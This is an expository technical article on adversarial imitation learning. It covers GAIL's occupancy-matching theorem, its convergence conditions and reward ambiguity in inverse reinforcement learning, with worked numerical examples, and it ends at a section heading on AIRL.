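# Whether Iterative Adversarial Refinement of a Learned Objective Converges on the Intended Goal

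## The training loop and three meanings of convergence

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert, which may be a person or another program. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the program to reproduce the action the expert took in each recorded situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the usual way this fails, in which small errors lead the program into situations the recordings never covered, where the errors accumulate.

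In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the program's, and the program trains to raise the score the classifier gives it. Both steps then repeat with the program's latest behaviour. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, GAIL. The classifier's score acts as a learned objective. Whether repeated rounds turn that objective into the expert's actual goal is a separate question from whether they produce a good imitator.

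### Why one round of training is not enough

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier once to tell recordings of a careful driver from recordings of a car steered at random. Almost any difference between the two is enough to separate them. The random car weaves, so a rule that checks only for weaving classifies every example correctly. A program that maximises its score under that rule can run a red light as long as it doesn't weave.

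Better negative examples help only to a limited extent. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses a logical formula about what must happen and when as its classifier, considers a car at a junction. An engineer can easily produce recordings of the car running a red light, but nobody can list in advance every other misbehaviour, such as stopping far short of the junction or repeatedly speeding up and braking. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in robots that work from camera images. Trial-and-error training takes the robot to views that were absent from the classifier's training data, where the classifier's probabilities can be badly wrong.

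Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, measured the damage in simulation. They trained a baseline classifier once, to distinguish snapshots of success from states that a randomly acting robot reached, and then used its output as the score. With this classifier, a four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its target ended at an average distance of 2.71. With a classifier that kept adding negative examples from the robot's current behaviour, the average was 0.64. For a robot arm pushing a cylinder to a mark, the final distance was 0.25 with the baseline and 0.09 with the updated classifier. In a small maze, the distances were 0.35 and 0.20, but results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be noise. Fu and colleagues also changed the form of the classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fresh negatives, though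 they very likely helped the four-legged robot.

An experiment with language models gives a cleaner comparison. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model to imitate the answers of GPT-5-Chat. When they froze the classifier, the smaller model's answers grew after about 300 training steps to as many as 1,300 tokens (word fragments), quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. The frozen classifier had trained on the smaller model's own earlier answers, so its negative examples were realistic but out of date. When Chi and colleagues kept training the classifier alongside the model, this growth did not appear over thousands of steps.

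### States, rewards and occupancy

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a driving simulator that illustrates the basic terms. The car drives on a highway at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the car and its neighbours. An *action* is a choice open to the driver, who can steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on the left or right. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "with a car two lengths ahead in the right lane, move to the middle lane nine times in ten". A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states and actions. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of driving, or 1,200 samples, for each driving style they wanted to teach.

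A *reward* is a number attached to each state or state-action pair, for instance −1 for every moment in collision. Some papers use a *cost*, which is a reward with its sign reversed. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its total reward. With the reward above, the car would learn to change lanes to avoid collisions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the expert's driving and looks for a reward under which that driving would be optimal. If the recorded driving has no collisions, IRL might assign collisions a negative reward.

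The *discriminator* is the classifier in the loop, and $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert. For example, if the expert always pulled out one length behind a lorry, staying in the lane at that point might get 0.1. The *learner* is the policy being trained. The *intended goal* is what the expert was trying to achieve, as distinct from what the recordings show.

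The theory also needs a way to describe a policy's behaviour as a whole. A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ under $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the expert goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. Later sections call this the 80/20 example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits add up to 10, with 8 for left and 2 for right. A policy's expected total reward is occupancy times reward, summed over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same total under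 every possible reward, including one that nobody has written down.

### One round of the loop

GAIL repeats four steps.

1. Run the learner with its current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Label every state-action pair in them "learner", and every pair in the expert's recordings "expert". Nobody inspects the learner's trajectories, and a flawless one gets the negative label too.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that $D$ rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
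4. Improve the learner by reinforcement learning, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward, and return to step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 are each one small update. Ho and Ermon cap the size of the policy step, so that a noisy estimate cannot throw the learner far off course. With $D$ as defined above, both updates act on a single expression:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

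The first average is over the learner's behaviour and the second is over the behaviour of the expert, $\pi_E$. The discriminator's update raises the expression and the learner's update lowers it. The last term is *entropy regularisation*, a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for keeping the learner's actions random. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on all but one of their nine control tasks. The loop is meant to reach a *saddle point*, a pair of learner and discriminator at which neither can improve by changing alone.

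The 80/20 example can be worked out by hand. Given equal amounts of data from the expert and the learner, the best discriminator scores an action as the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's frequencies.

| Learner goes left | D(left) | D(right) | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
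| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the learner chooses left 50% of the time, the reward pushes it towards left. If it overshoots to 90%, right earns a higher reward and the push reverses. At 80% the two rewards are equal, so they don't push the learner either way, and the discriminator no longer reflects the expert's preference for left.

Implementations differ in what they do with old negatives. GAIL's published algorithm uses only the latest batch. Liu and colleagues add each round's trajectories to a growing data set. *SERL* (2024), which presents a software suite for training robots, describes the same kind of accumulation.

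The design closely follows generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator produces fake data, a discriminator separates fake from real, and each trains against the other until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The learner corresponds to the generator, and the expert's occupancy measure to the distribution of real data. The parallel is imperfect, because an image generator controls everything its discriminator sees and a robot does not. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) gives brightness and the initial arrangement of a scene as examples of differences the robot cannot control. As the learner improves at the task, the relevant differences shrink and the discriminator relies more on these incidental ones, a problem that fresh negatives alone do not fix.

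### Settling, matching and recovering the goal

Convergence can mean that the updates settle, that the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, or that the learned objective is the intended goal.

Settling, which concerns only the updates, means that the discriminator and learner approach a saddle point and stay near it. The design does not ensure this, and a learner that jumps from 50% to 90% in the 80/20 example may jump back just as far on the next round. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warns in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that a classifier trained only against the learner's current strategy can cycle indefinitely, and recommends training against all the strategies so far. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a limited version of that advice to language models by mixing older answers into the negatives.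 Without the older answers, the reward shifts after every update, and a kind of bad answer missing from the latest batch drops out of the discriminator's training even if the model can still produce it.

A loop can settle without the learner matching the expert. If the discriminator has access to only a few features of the behaviour, it may be unable to tell the two apart even though they differ in every other way. The learner may also be unable to do something the expert does. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot learn to do so. The discriminator can then keep relying on the rule "If it collects a star, it's a human", and a learner trained to chase stars may end with very few points, though it could have scored as well as the human. A learner that always goes left in the 80/20 example shows *mode collapse*, which means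 it reproduces only some of the expert's ways of acting. Total reward, a common measure in experiments, can fail to reveal this, because the always-left learner scores as well as the expert if left and right earn the same.

Recovering the goal requires the learned objective itself to be right, and this can fail even when the behaviour matches well. In one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The learned controller did nearly the same, with a middle-lane figure of 1.00, equal to the demonstrator's, and a collision figure of 0.054 against 0.060. The demonstrator was indifferent to collisions, so the intended goal gives them a weight of zero, but the learned reward gave them +0.0094. This weight hardly mattered on that highway, since the middle lane had a weight of +0.81, but taken by itself it rewards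 a driver for crashing. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

This problem applies to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in general. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes IRL as underconstrained because many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and some of them imply different behaviour in states that the expert never visited. The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a program has exactly the right reward but drives badly because its reinforcement learning is weak.

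### From apprenticeship learning to GAIL

The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour dates from 2000, when Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng showed how to get good behaviour without identifying which of those rewards is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "in the right lane" or "in collision", and summarised each policy by its discounted feature totals. In each round, their algorithm finds the weights that best separate the expert from all the policies found so far. This is equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with the expert labelled +1 and the earlier policies −1. The algorithm then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the policies labelled −1.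 It stops when no choice of weights separates the expert from these policies by more than a small margin. A suitable mixture of the policies then performs almost as well as the expert under the unknown reward.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) recasts the procedure as a two-player zero-sum game. The apprentice picks a policy, and an opponent picks the reward under which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from every round. For $k$ features, the number of rounds it needs grows with $\ln k$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k \ln k$. If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, the apprentice can also outperform the expert by departing from the expert's behaviour, so a mismatch between the two is not always a failure.

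Both methods depend on a hand-picked list of features and solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Ho and Ermon replaced the list with a neural network and the complete solution with a single policy step, and they supported the design with a theorem about matching occupancy measures. They had little interest in the reward itself. IRL takes a lot of computation and yields a cost function from which a learner must still work out how to act, so they asked why anyone who wants an imitator should learn one at all. Interest in the reward returned with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 variant whose discriminator has a fixed form from which researchers can read out a reward.

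## What the occupancy-matching theorem proves

Ho and Ermon analysed a two-stage procedure in which IRL first produces a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that cost function. They proved that the resulting policy solves the single problem of bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's while keeping the learner's actions random. The penalty on cost functions in the first stage determines how closeness is measured. An engineer who only wants the policy can therefore solve the matching problem directly, as GAIL does, using one particular measure of closeness.

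### Replacing policies with occupancy measures

The argument uses costs, so the learner tries to minimize the total. The expected total cost $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$, like the expected total reward, is a sum of occupancy times cost. In the 80/20 example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the expert's discounted visits are 8 to left and 2 to right, so if left costs 1 and right costs 3, the expected total is $8 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 14$. This sum is linear in the occupancy measure, so an occupancy measure halfway between those of two policies has a cost halfway between theirs.

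Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits to a state have to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s \mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a)$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a)$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a$ in state $s'$. In the 80/20 example, this equation makes the total 10, because 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. The valid occupancy measures are then all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 10, which form a line segment with the always-left policy at one end and the always-right policy at the other. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general version, in which the valid set is the smallest convex shape containing the occupancy measures of all deterministic policies. A shape is convex if the average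 of any two of its members is also a member.

Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Ho and Ermon state this as Proposition 3.1, which they take from Syed, Bowling and Schapire's *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008). The policy's probability of choosing an action in a state is the number of times the action is taken there divided by the number of visits to the state, so an action taken on 8 of 10 visits has a probability of 80%. Earlier apprenticeship algorithms returned mixtures of policies, and Syed and colleagues used this result to replace each mixture with a single policy. For example, a mixture might use a coin toss to pick one of two drivers. The first always takes a certain side road and turns left at its end, while the second takes it one time in ten and turns right. The first driver accounts for ten in eleven visits to that junction, so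 the equivalent single policy turns left there 91% of the time, rather than the 50% that averaging the two drivers' rules would give.

As the example shows, averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging policies, and this matters for optimisation. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a matching objective of this kind is generally not convex in the policy but is convex in the occupancy measure.

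The one-to-one result does not cover states that a policy never visits, because the division there is zero by zero. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that equal occupancy measures fix the policy only in visited states. A single learner that exactly matches the expert's occupancy measure in the expert's own environment never reaches the unvisited states, so its policy in them does not matter. In a game, another player can steer the learner into those states, and they give a case in which an exact match still leaves a player open to losses that grow in proportion to the effective length of the game.

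An approximate match also limits how far the learner's reward can fall below the expert's. Let $\epsilon$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, each scaled to add up to one. For every reward that depends only on states and actions and lies between −1 and 1, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, a standard bound that Bergerault and colleagues restate. In the 80/20 example, a learner that goes left half the time has an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the bound is 6. A reward of +1 for left and −1 for right produces exactly that shortfall.

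### From a cost function to a matching problem

Ho and Ermon use a form of IRL that includes an entropy bonus, $H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log\pi(a \mid s)]$, with later steps discounted. Given a cost function $c$, reinforcement learning minimises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - H(\pi)$. IRL looks for the cost function under which the expert does best compared with the strongest alternative policy:

$$\max_c\; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]$$

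The regulariser $\psi$ is a convex penalty on cost functions. Ho and Ermon include it because they allow $c$ to be any function of state and action, and without it IRL would overfit a finite set of recordings.

The theorem uses the *convex conjugate* of $\psi$:

$$\psi^*(x) = \sup_c\; \Big(\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\Big) - \psi(c)$$

Suppose an opponent chooses a cost function $c$ after the learner has chosen a policy. The opponent collects the learner's total cost minus the expert's, and pays a fee of $\psi(c)$. The most the opponent can make is the conjugate $\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)$, where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. For example, let the fee be half the sum of the squared costs, and suppose the learner goes left 5 times and right 5 times, while the expert goes left 8 times and right 2 times. The opponent does best by setting the cost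 of left at −3 and the cost of right at +3. It then collects 18, pays a fee of 9 and keeps 9. With this fee, the conjugate is half the squared distance between the two occupancy measures.

Ho and Ermon's central result, Proposition 3.2, is that IRL followed by reinforcement learning returns the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\; \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) - H(\pi)$$

These numbers follow the preprint. In the conference paper, the one-to-one result is Lemma 3.1, the central result is Proposition 3.1, and the exact-matching result below is Proposition 3.2.

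The proof compares two orders of play: in IRL the cost function is chosen first and the learner responds with a policy, while in the matching problem the policy comes first and the opponent responds with a cost function. Moving second is usually an advantage, so the two problems could have had different solutions. They agree because the payoff is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost function, and because the set of valid occupancy measures is convex and compact. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem guarantees that the matching solution and the IRL cost function form a saddle point. IRL finds the cost function in this pair, and reinforcement learning on that cost function finds the policy.

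The last step depends on the entropy bonus. If left and right have the same cost and there is no bonus, every policy in the 80/20 example is optimal, and reinforcement learning could return any of them. The same is true at GAIL's solution when $\lambda$ is zero. Ho and Ermon prove that entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so with the bonus each cost function has exactly one optimal policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this result from entropy to any strictly convex regulariser.

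### Exact matching, with costs as prices

If $\psi$ is constant, it penalizes every cost function the opponent could choose equally. Suppose the expert's visits to left and right are 8 and 2, while the learner's are 5 and 5. A cost of $-k$ for left and $+k$ for right makes the learner's total cost exceed the expert's by $6k$, and the opponent can increase $k$ without limit. Any mismatch therefore carries an infinite penalty, which entropy cannot offset, so the learner's occupancy measure must equal the expert's exactly, as Corollary 3.2.1 states.

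Ho and Ermon prove the corollary separately by maximising entropy subject to $\rho(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$ for every state-action pair. Only the expert's occupancy measure satisfies these constraints, but the method of solution explains what the learned cost is. Duality replaces each constraint with a cost $c(s,a)$ per visit, which can be negative. The cost rises if the learner visits the pair more often than the expert does and falls if it visits less often. At the optimal costs, the learner matches the expert's visits without the constraints, and these costs form the cost function that IRL returns. Gleave and Toyer interpret methods that match feature totals in the same way, with the penalty weights on mismatched features becoming the weights of a reward.

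The 80/20 example has a single state, so a learner with the entropy bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the penalty on that action. In the table, each penalty starts at zero and changes by 0.1 times the learner's excess visits.

| Round | Price of left | Price of right | Learner goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 65% |
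| 3 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 71% |
| 4 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 75% |
| Limit | −0.69 | 0.69 | 80% |

This procedure is *dual ascent*, and Ho and Ermon interpret the older IRL algorithms as forms of it. Each round solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, which takes one line of arithmetic here but can take days for a robot. Only the difference between the two dual variables, $\ln 4$ or about 1.39, affects the learner, so adding 1 to both would change nothing. More generally, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that each optimal occupancy measure corresponds to a class of equivalent rewards.

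Unlike the preprint, the published version assumes that the expert visits every state-action pair with positive frequency. Without this condition, suitable prices may not exist. An expert who goes left 99% of the time requires a price difference of 4.6, one who goes left 99.9% of the time requires 6.9, and no finite difference is enough for an expert who always goes left. Real demonstrations will often violate the condition, since competent drivers never steer off the road on purpose. For their other results, Ho and Ermon assume that the IRL problem has a solution.

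### Why exact matching is impractical

Ho and Ermon do not recommend the constant regulariser, because in practice the expert's occupancy measure comes from a limited set of recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and a learner that matched them exactly would avoid those pairs only because the data are missing. Even the 80/20 example has this problem. A sample of five choices contains no right turn about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and a learner that matched such a sample exactly would always go left.

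An exact match may be impossible because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, a finite sample may not follow the environment's true transition probabilities. For example, if a car is randomly placed behind a lorry half the time, but the recordings show it there 70% of the time, no policy can reproduce the recorded figure.

The number of constraints is another obstacle, because every state-action pair has one. The largest of Ho and Ermon's tasks, a simulated humanoid, has 376 continuous sensor readings and 17 continuous controls. Even if each reading had only two possible values, there would be more than $10^{113}$ states. The smallest data set for that task held 80 trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each.

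Earlier apprenticeship methods avoided this difficulty by restricting the cost function to weighted sums of a few features. In Ho and Ermon's framework, such a restriction is a regulariser that is zero for cost functions inside the permitted class and infinite outside it. The conjugate is then the largest cost difference between the learner and the expert that any function in the class can produce. If the squares of the weights sum to at most 1, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, the conjugate is the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature totals. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in Syed and Schapire's, it is the learner's largest excess over the expert on any single feature. Both quantities are simple to calculate, which lets these methods scale to large environments.

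If the cost functions are restricted, the learner may no longer match the expert. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20%, and the only feature is whether the car avoids the obstacle. Every permitted cost function then gives left and right the same cost, so the entropy bonus makes the learner choose each half the time, whatever the expert did. Ho and Ermon explain that such failures occur because the procedure has to encode the expert's behaviour as a permitted cost function. In this example, no permitted cost function encodes the 80/20 split.

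A class with the right features can also be too small. If left and right each have a feature, and the squares of the two weights must add up to at most 1, the largest possible cost difference is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. That is just enough for the 80/20 expert, who requires a difference of 1.39. An expert who goes left 90% of the time requires 2.20, so the learner's share of left turns would stop at about 80%. Enlarging the class by a constant factor fixes this problem but does not supply a missing feature.

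Syed and colleagues describe two extremes in the number of features. With a single feature, the true reward is known and the task is ordinary reinforcement learning. With one feature for every state-action pair, the feature totals are the occupancy measure, and the apprentice starts with essentially no knowledge of which policies are better. Exact matching comes from the second extreme, where the problem is also largest.

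### How GAIL's objective becomes a classification loss

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost function but penalises a mismatch by a finite amount. For costs that are negative everywhere, they chose

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-c(s,a) - \log(1 - e^{c(s,a)})\big]$$

and they made the penalty infinite for all other costs. The formula becomes clearer after the substitution $c = \log(1-D)$, which pairs each negative cost with a number $D$ between 0 and 1. The opponent's fee for each expert visit is then $-\log(1-D) - \log D$. It is lowest at $D = 0.5$ and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. The opponent's earnings minus the fee are

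$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\log(1-D) + \sum_{s,a}\rho_E\big[\log(1-D) + \log D\big]$$

The two terms in $\rho_E\log(1-D)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \sup_D\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]$$

Apart from the entropy term, both of GAIL's updates act on this expression. The discriminator is the opponent, and GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is the cost with its sign reversed. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) write the objective in this form in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, whereas Ho and Ermon's $D$ is the probability of "learner".

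Substituting the best discriminator, $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, gives, after both occupancy measures have been scaled to add up to one, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* minus the constant $2\ln 2$. As Ho and Ermon define it, the divergence is

$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) = D_{KL}\Big(\rho_\pi \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{\rho_\pi+\rho_E}{2}\Big) + D_{KL}\Big(\rho_E \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{\rho_\pi+\rho_E}{2}\Big)$$

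where $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p\log(p/q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The sum is zero only if the occupancy measures are equal, and reaches its maximum of $2\ln 2$, about 1.39, if they have no state-action pair in common.

If the learner in the 80/20 example goes left half the time, the average of its distribution and the expert's is 65% left and 35% right. The learner's KL divergence from this average is 0.047 and the expert's is 0.054, for a total of about 0.10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The table repeats the calculation for other learners.

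| Learner goes left | Best classification objective | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.285 | 0.101 |
| 80% | −1.386 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.366 | 0.020 |
| 100% | −1.237 | 0.150 |

GAIL's penalty for a mismatch is finite, so an entropy bonus can outweigh it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best learner in the 80/20 example goes left about 76% of the time. The effect is negligible at $\lambda = 0.001$, the value Ho and Ermon used to improve their results on a simulated reaching arm, but GAIL's solution matches the expert exactly only at $\lambda = 0$.

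The divergence also does not measure how much a mismatch matters. Suppose an expert driver never collides, and a learner drives identically except that 1% of its visits are collisions. The divergence is about 0.007 nats, less than a tenth of that for the 50% learner above, whose extra right turns may be harmless. This makes no difference if the learner matches the expert exactly, but a learner that falls short could have a low divergence and still drive dangerously.

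In an appendix, Ho and Ermon construct other regularisers, one for each classification loss in a broad family, and each leads to a different divergence between occupancy measures. A survey published in October 2026, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, treats how to measure the difference between distributions as the central question in imitation by matching. It proposes measures from optimal transport, a theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

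### Conditions on the result

The theorem assumes that the expert's exact occupancy measure is known and that the cost can be any function. Allowing any cost function becomes a problem when recordings replace the exact measure. In a continuous environment, a learner will almost never repeat a recorded state-action pair exactly, so an unrestricted discriminator could memorise the recordings and score them near 1 and everything else near 0. The divergence would then stay at its maximum of 1.39 however well the learner drove. GAIL works in practice only because its discriminator is a neural network of limited size that gives similar scores to similar situations. This makes it a restricted cost class, though a far richer one than a list of features, so the guarantee of an exact match does not strictly apply.

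Ho and Ermon also prove their results only for finite sets of states and actions, while most of their experiments use continuous ones. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends one part of the argument, the description of valid occupancy measures as a convex set, to continuous spaces. So the theorem plausibly holds there too, though the minimax step would need its own proof.

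The theorem's most important condition for an adversarial refinement loop is that the loop has reached the saddle point. The theorem describes that point but gives no procedure for reaching it. In the 80/20 example, dual ascent reached it by solving the learner's problem completely in every round. GAIL instead takes one small step for each side and updates neural network weights, in which the objective is not convex. Four years after GAIL appeared, Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) wrote in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* that very little was known about whether such updates arrive at the expert's policy. *C-GAIL* (2024) reports that the training loss oscillates in practice.

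## Why matching behaviour does not identify the goal

If the loop reaches its saddle point with no entropy bonus, the learner matches the expert exactly. Every state-action pair they visit then has a $D$ of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69, as both actions did in the 80/20 example. A constant reward does not rank any behaviour above another, so it would not teach a second learner, trained from scratch, to favour left in that example or to keep a car on the road. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject GAIL's discriminator as a reward for this reason.

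The score is constant only on visited pairs. Elsewhere the formula for the best discriminator divides zero by zero, and the network's output depends on what remains from earlier rounds. An entropy bonus also keeps the reward higher for the action the expert prefers. In the 80/20 example, setting $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps the learner at 76% left, and the reward for left stays about 0.11 above the reward for right. This difference approaches zero as $\lambda$ does.

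### Reward shaping

A designer could build an algorithm that still holds a reward after the match, but the expert's behaviour does not determine which reward that should be. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of rewards that share an optimal policy. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

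$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$. If the starting state has a potential of 5, every trajectory from it loses exactly 5, so the best trajectory stays the same. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping also leaves the policy unchanged for an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

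The cancellation works for any transition probabilities, as long as the reward can depend on the next state. GAIL's reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can include shaping only by crediting each action with the potential of the state it led to during training. That credit is wrong if the action later leads to a different state.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states, which can be pictured as a depot, a customer and a toll booth. A courier starts at the depot and can turn left to the customer or right to the toll booth. The courier collects 1 on the way back from the customer and pays 1 on the way back from the toll booth. With no discounting, potentials of 1 at the customer, −1 at the toll booth and 0 at the depot produce the shaped reward in the last column.

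| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the depot | 0 | +1 |
| Turn right at the depot | 0 | −1 |
| Return from the customer | +1 | 0 |
| Return from the toll booth | −1 | 0 |

Both rewards make left the better turn, so nobody can tell from a recording of the courier which reward it is following. If roadworks swap the two roads, so that left leads to the toll booth, the courier should turn right under the true reward. But a learner trained on the shaped reward still gets +1 for turning left, so it pays the toll on every trip.

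### Preferences, noise and mistakes

The 80/20 example has one state, so shaping can only add a constant to both rewards. The recordings are still ambiguous because they do not show why the expert sometimes goes right.

A softly rational expert chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. With a single state, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau$, the temperature, is the weight on the entropy bonus. If the expert goes left four times as often as right, the reward for left must exceed the reward for right by $\tau\ln 4$. This gap is 1.39 at temperature 1, the same as in dual ascent, and 2.77 at temperature 2.

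These two experts produce identical recordings but would react differently to a penalty of 2 for going left. The first expert's gap would become −0.61, and its share of left turns would fall to about 35%. The second expert's gap would still be positive, at 0.77, and its share would fall only to about 60%.

A third expert always wants to go left but slips one time in five. Any positive gap between the left and right rewards fits this expert's behaviour. A learner that knew the goal would always go left, but one that matches the expert perfectly also copies the slips. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the matching learner makes 2 discounted right turns out of 10, and each loses the whole of that gap.

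*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this ambiguity. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who always goes left may want to go left and plan well, want to go right and reliably choose the worst action, or want nothing and go left regardless.

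Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, they argue, absurd explanations like the last two are among the simplest, while a realistic account of human biases takes a longer program. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it also gives an explanation with the opposite goal that is about as long as the original. The basic ambiguity does not depend on this argument about simplicity, which is only semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.

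More recordings do not necessarily help. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates superficial ambiguity, such as a constant added to every reward, from ambiguity that an observer can remove by watching the expert in several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, which can remain after any number of environments, because a planner that minimises reward does so in all of them. They conclude that the observer must make assumptions about what people want or how they err. They note that people must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The result therefore limits what recordings can reveal by themselves, but an engineer can still add assumptions, such as that drivers seldom crash on purpose.

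### How AIRL keeps a reward

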